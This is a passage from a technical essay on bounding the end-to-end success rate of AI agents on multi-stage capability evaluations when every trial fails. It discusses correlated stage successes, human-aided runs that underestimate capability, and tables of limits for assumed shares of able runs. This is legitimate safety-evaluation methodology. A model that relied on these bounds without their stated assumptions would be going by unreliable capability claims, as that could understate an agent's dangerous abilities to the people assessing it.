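Trials may also share a cause of failure. If a broken tool made all forty fail, they provide little more evidence than one trial would. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative limits from failure-free software testing, allowing for the assessor's doubts about whether the tests are independent.

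### Why the record can't supply a mixture model

Forty failures in forty runs, with one trial per run, carry no information about how much runs differ, as the previous section explained. If the mean success rate is 5%, the probability of forty failures is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, whether every run has a rate of exactly 5% or one run in twenty always succeeds and the rest always fail. A maximum-likelihood fit would set the mean to zero, where the intraclass correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero).

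Forty failures show that the true average success rate is probably below 8.8%, but not that it is zero. Singh and Singh note that the usual ambiguity about rates beyond the number of trials disappears in some boundary cases, including zero success. If the true average is zero, every run has a success rate of zero, and so does the whole task. But they also warn that a range calculated by treating observed frequencies as exact is not a confidence interval. Making that mistake here would mean concluding from forty failures that the agent cannot do the task.

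Even after very long runs of failures, estimates depend somewhat on the success rate we assume. In the CodeContests data that Singh and Singh reanalysed, 87 of 140 programming problems had no successes in 10,000 attempts. If those problems have a success rate of exactly zero, 71.3% of the benchmark's problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With a standard adjustment that adds half a success to each count, the figure is 67.8%.

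### Is an all-or-nothing agent realistic?

Nobody has observed an agent that passes every stage in one run out of eleven and fails every stage in the rest. Agents fail for many unrelated reasons, such as mistyping a command or misreading an error message, and a good plan doesn't prevent all of these. Measured links between stages are also often weak. In the household experiment described earlier, the correlation between steps within the same game was only 0.035. Raising the limit 1,500-fold to allow for such a hypothetical agent could make imperfect stage tests look useless.

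This objection is persuasive against 8.8% as a best guess. Bishop and Povyakalo similarly describe their limit as a worst case, not a realistic estimate. But the objection doesn't justify the limit of 1 in 16,600, because the all-or-nothing agent can be made much more realistic without bringing the resulting limit close to that figure.

Suppose no run has a success probability above c at any stage. The forty failures limit the lowest of the four average stage rates to 8.8%, and a run that passes that stage must still pass the other three, each with probability at most c. The end-to-end rate is therefore at most 0.0881 × c³. If the best runs pass each stage 90% of the time, the limit is 6.4%. If they pass each stage half the time, it is still 1.1%, about 180 times as high as 1 in 16,600. The limit falls to 1 in 16,600 only when c is also 8.8%, so that no run is better than the average one.

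The share of runs that can pass every stage may also be much smaller. If it is one in a hundred, all forty trials fail 67% of the time. If it is one in a thousand, all forty fail 96% of the time, and the end-to-end rate is still at least 17 times higher than the limit for identical runs. It matters whether an agent occasionally finds an approach that works, and forty failures are weak evidence that it doesn't.

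A weak correlation between stages doesn't determine the end-to-end success rate either. Suppose the average stage rate is 8.8% and the correlation is 0.035. If success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the end-to-end rate is about 1 in 3,600. But the same mean and correlation are also consistent with one run in 300 succeeding at every stage, which gives an end-to-end rate of about 1 in 290. With a correlation of 0.4, close to the highest in the household experiment, even the Beta distribution gives about 1 in 59.

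### Evidence for a limit on shared variation

An evaluator who wants to claim a limit below 8.8% needs evidence beyond the failed stage trials. The evaluator could, for example, use an easier version of the task, or a cheaper and weaker agent on a task it sometimes completes, then run the whole task many times and compare the success rate with the product of the stage rates measured from prepared starts. A thousand full runs at a true rate of 1% give about ten successes, give or take three, enough to reveal a tenfold error in the product. If the true rate never exceeded twenty times the product across many such tests, the evaluator might multiply 1 in 16,600 by twenty and claim a limit of about 1 in 830.

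This extrapolation can fail in two ways. First, the same correlation causes a larger error when success is rarer, so a small error on an easy task doesn't rule out a large one on a hard task. Second, the distribution of success probabilities depends on the agent, tasks and grader. Milletarì and Kundu point out that changing either the agent or the mix of tasks can change it. The fact that a weaker agent never has a good run is therefore no evidence that a stronger agent won't have one.

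Inherited starts measure the survivors' success rate directly, but if every trial has failed, there are no survivors to start from. The evaluator would have to keep running stage one until some runs pass. If 340 runs produced 30 survivors and all 30 then failed stage two, the evaluator would have 340 failed full runs and an upper limit of 1.1% on the full-run success rate. Running stage two ten more times from each survivor would tighten that limit only if the survivors are similar to one another, which is again an assumption about shared variation.

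Aided runs, in which a human helps the agent when it gets stuck, can show what the agent does at later stages when it continues from its own earlier work. The DeepMind team tried to convert such help into a probability. At each step, a human expert went through the agent's possible next actions, from most to least probable under the model, and chose the first that seemed useful. Choosing the action in position i multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

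Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task they tested. Each step contributes a factor of at most 1/2, even when the expert accepts the agent's first choice. An agent that needed no help over ten steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of at most 1 in 1,024. This error is also unsafe for an inability argument, because it makes the agent seem less capable than it is.

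Failed runs with help can still put an upper limit on the success rate without help, provided help never makes success less likely. If forty runs with help all fail, that limit is 8.8%. If help makes success ten times more likely, the limit falls to 0.88%. But the factor of ten has to be measured on a task where the agent sometimes succeeds without help, and it may not carry over to another task or model. In the network experiment described earlier, a hint helped one Gemini model but hurt a newer one.

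Engineers who assess hardware often assume a value for the proportion of a component's failures that also affect the other components. Bishop and Povyakalo report that this proportion, called the *beta factor*, typically ranges from 0.01 to 0.3. If the same proportions of an agent's stage successes came from runs that pass every stage, the limit from the forty failures would range from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 38. Nobody has shown that these hardware factors apply to agents. Bishop and Povyakalo considered adding a similar constraint to their software model, but wrote that it would be difficult to justify without further research.

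### Reporting the limit for an assumed able share

Because the assumption matters so much, an evaluator should publish the limit for several values of it. In the simplest version, at most a share s of runs is able and passes every stage, and the other runs pass each stage independently with probability p. The steps for forty failures are:

1. A stage trial fails only if the run is not able and also fails the stage, so its chance of failing is (1 − s)(1 − p).
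2. At 97.5% confidence, (1 − s)(1 − p) must be at least 0.025^(1/40), which is 0.9119.
3. For the chosen s, find the largest p that satisfies this. With s = 1%, 1 − p = 0.9119/0.99, so p = 7.9%.
4. The limit on the end-to-end rate is s + (1 − s)p⁴. Here it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.079⁴, or 1.004%.

The table also gives the limit if able runs pass each stage only half the time.

| Able share is at most | Limit if able runs always pass | Limit if able runs pass each stage half the time |
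|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 16,600 | 1 in 16,600 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 320 |
| Any share consistent with the forty failures | 1 in 11 | 1 in 91 |

In the middle column, once the able share reaches 0.1%, the limit nearly equals the share the evaluator assumed. The forty failures do little more than rule out shares above 8.8%.

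The evaluator can also work backward from the claim they want to make. To claim an end-to-end success rate below 1 in 1,000, they must assume that at most about 0.09% of runs always pass, or that at most about 1.5% pass each stage half the time. The report should state that assumption and the evidence for it next to the claim. Without such evidence, supporting the claim directly would take about 3,700 full runs, all of them failures.

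Some evaluators may prefer to state how confident they are that the stages are unrelated. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, take a similar approach to software with two channels whose failures may not be independent. Their bounds use the assessor's probability that the dependence between the channels is "not worse than independence".

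For the record with no failures, an evaluator can roughly combine the two limits by averaging them, weighted by how likely each is to apply. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the stages are no worse than independent would get 0.9 × 0.006% + 0.1 × 8.8%, or about 0.9%. This average is not a confidence limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the stages are worse than independent. To bring it below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would have to be about 99% sure.
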